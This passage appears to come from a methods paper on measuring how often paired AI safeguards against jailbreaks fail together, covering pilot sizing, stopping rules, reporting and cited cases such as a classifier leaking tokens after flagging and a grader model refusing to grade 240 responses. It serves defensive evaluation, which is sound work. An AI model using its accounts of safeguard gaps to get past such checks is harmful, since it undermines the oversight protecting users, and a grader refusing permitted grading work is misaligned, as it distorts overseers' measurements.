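### A staged plan

For two safeguards that probably each fail about 1% of the time, the evaluator could begin with a pilot of 3,000 paired trials, each from a different attack idea if possible. The safeguards should record their decisions without blocking anything, so that every trial has two outcomes. The pilot should produce about 30 failures of each safeguard, and 30 failures would give an exact 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.4% for each rate. The equivalence test would need about 90,000 trials if both rates were at the top of that range and about 400,000 if both were at the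 bottom (calculated), so it makes sense to wait for the pilot results before setting the final budget.

The pilot is also large enough to detect a tenfold excess. If two or more joint failures come from different attack ideas, the evaluator should first have a person check the labels. If the labels are correct, the failures would be a reason to look at what those attacks have in common, and perhaps replace a safeguard, before paying for a larger test.

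If the pilot finds no large excess, the evaluator can run new prompts through the cheaper safeguard first and use the results to choose which ones to test on the more expensive safeguard, as in the 1% case above. A developer who needs only the joint failure rate can skip the prompts that the cheaper safeguard blocked.

Testing could stop at the eighth joint failure or at a maximum number of screened prompts, whichever comes first. It is best to start counting from zero after the pilot. Only pairs with few joint failures in the pilot reach this stage, so including the pilot results would make a pair look safer than it is. If the eighth joint failure comes first, the estimated joint failure rate has a relative error of about 40%.

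If the test reaches the maximum number of trials first, the evaluator can still report an exact upper limit. For example, two joint failures in 30,000 prompts put the joint failure rate below 0.021% with 95% confidence (calculated), nearly 50 times lower than each safeguard's 1% failure rate. The stopping rule doesn't invalidate this limit, because a test that reaches the maximum with two joint failures would have produced the same count without the rule. An evaluator who wants to pass the equivalence test should run the full number of trials calculated after the pilot, because eight joint failures are too few for that test.

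Some of the final trials should go through the deployed system, because replaying saved prompts through each safeguard separately would not reveal a fault in the software that connects them. Such a fault can disable several safeguards at once. In the 2025 program, a software error let through up to 128 tokens, or word fragments, after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one tester's attack appear to work on every question.

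### What to report

A reader who wants to check a claim about two safeguards, or combine it with later tests, needs the following:

- all four counts, before any correction, and the fraction of blocked prompts that the second safeguard saw
- the number of different attack ideas, target questions and testers
- who or what produced the attacks, which safeguards they were designed to beat, and how much time or computing they had
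- the rule for labelling an outcome as a failure, including escalations and cases the grader declined to judge
- the version and threshold of each safeguard
- the stopping rule, and the interval method with its level and whether it is one-sided

The result can depend on who attacks and which safeguard the attacks were designed to beat. In the bounty program for one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, 569,000 queries produced no attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the program found such attacks with automated tools and a lot of effort. OpenAI notes that its fixed set of jailbreaks makes older models look worse because the attacks were designed against them. Similarly, attacks designed to beat one safeguard in a pair would raise that safeguard's failure rate and could make the other look more complementary than it is.

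The labelling rule can matter as much as the choice of interval. The language model that graded attacks for Alotaibi and Ahmed refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Another grader found that 167 of the 240 were successful attacks. Counting all 240 as blocked attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

Evaluators need to check which model is acting as the safeguard on every call. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus as a judge but received an older one in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the change was detectable only from the logged model name. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud collection and 32% of those in another. Judgments also depend on how the evaluator presents the inputs. When the judges saw sampled actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, between 6% and 12% of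 their miss labels changed. Changes that large would make any estimate unreliable for safeguards that fail on 1% of inputs.
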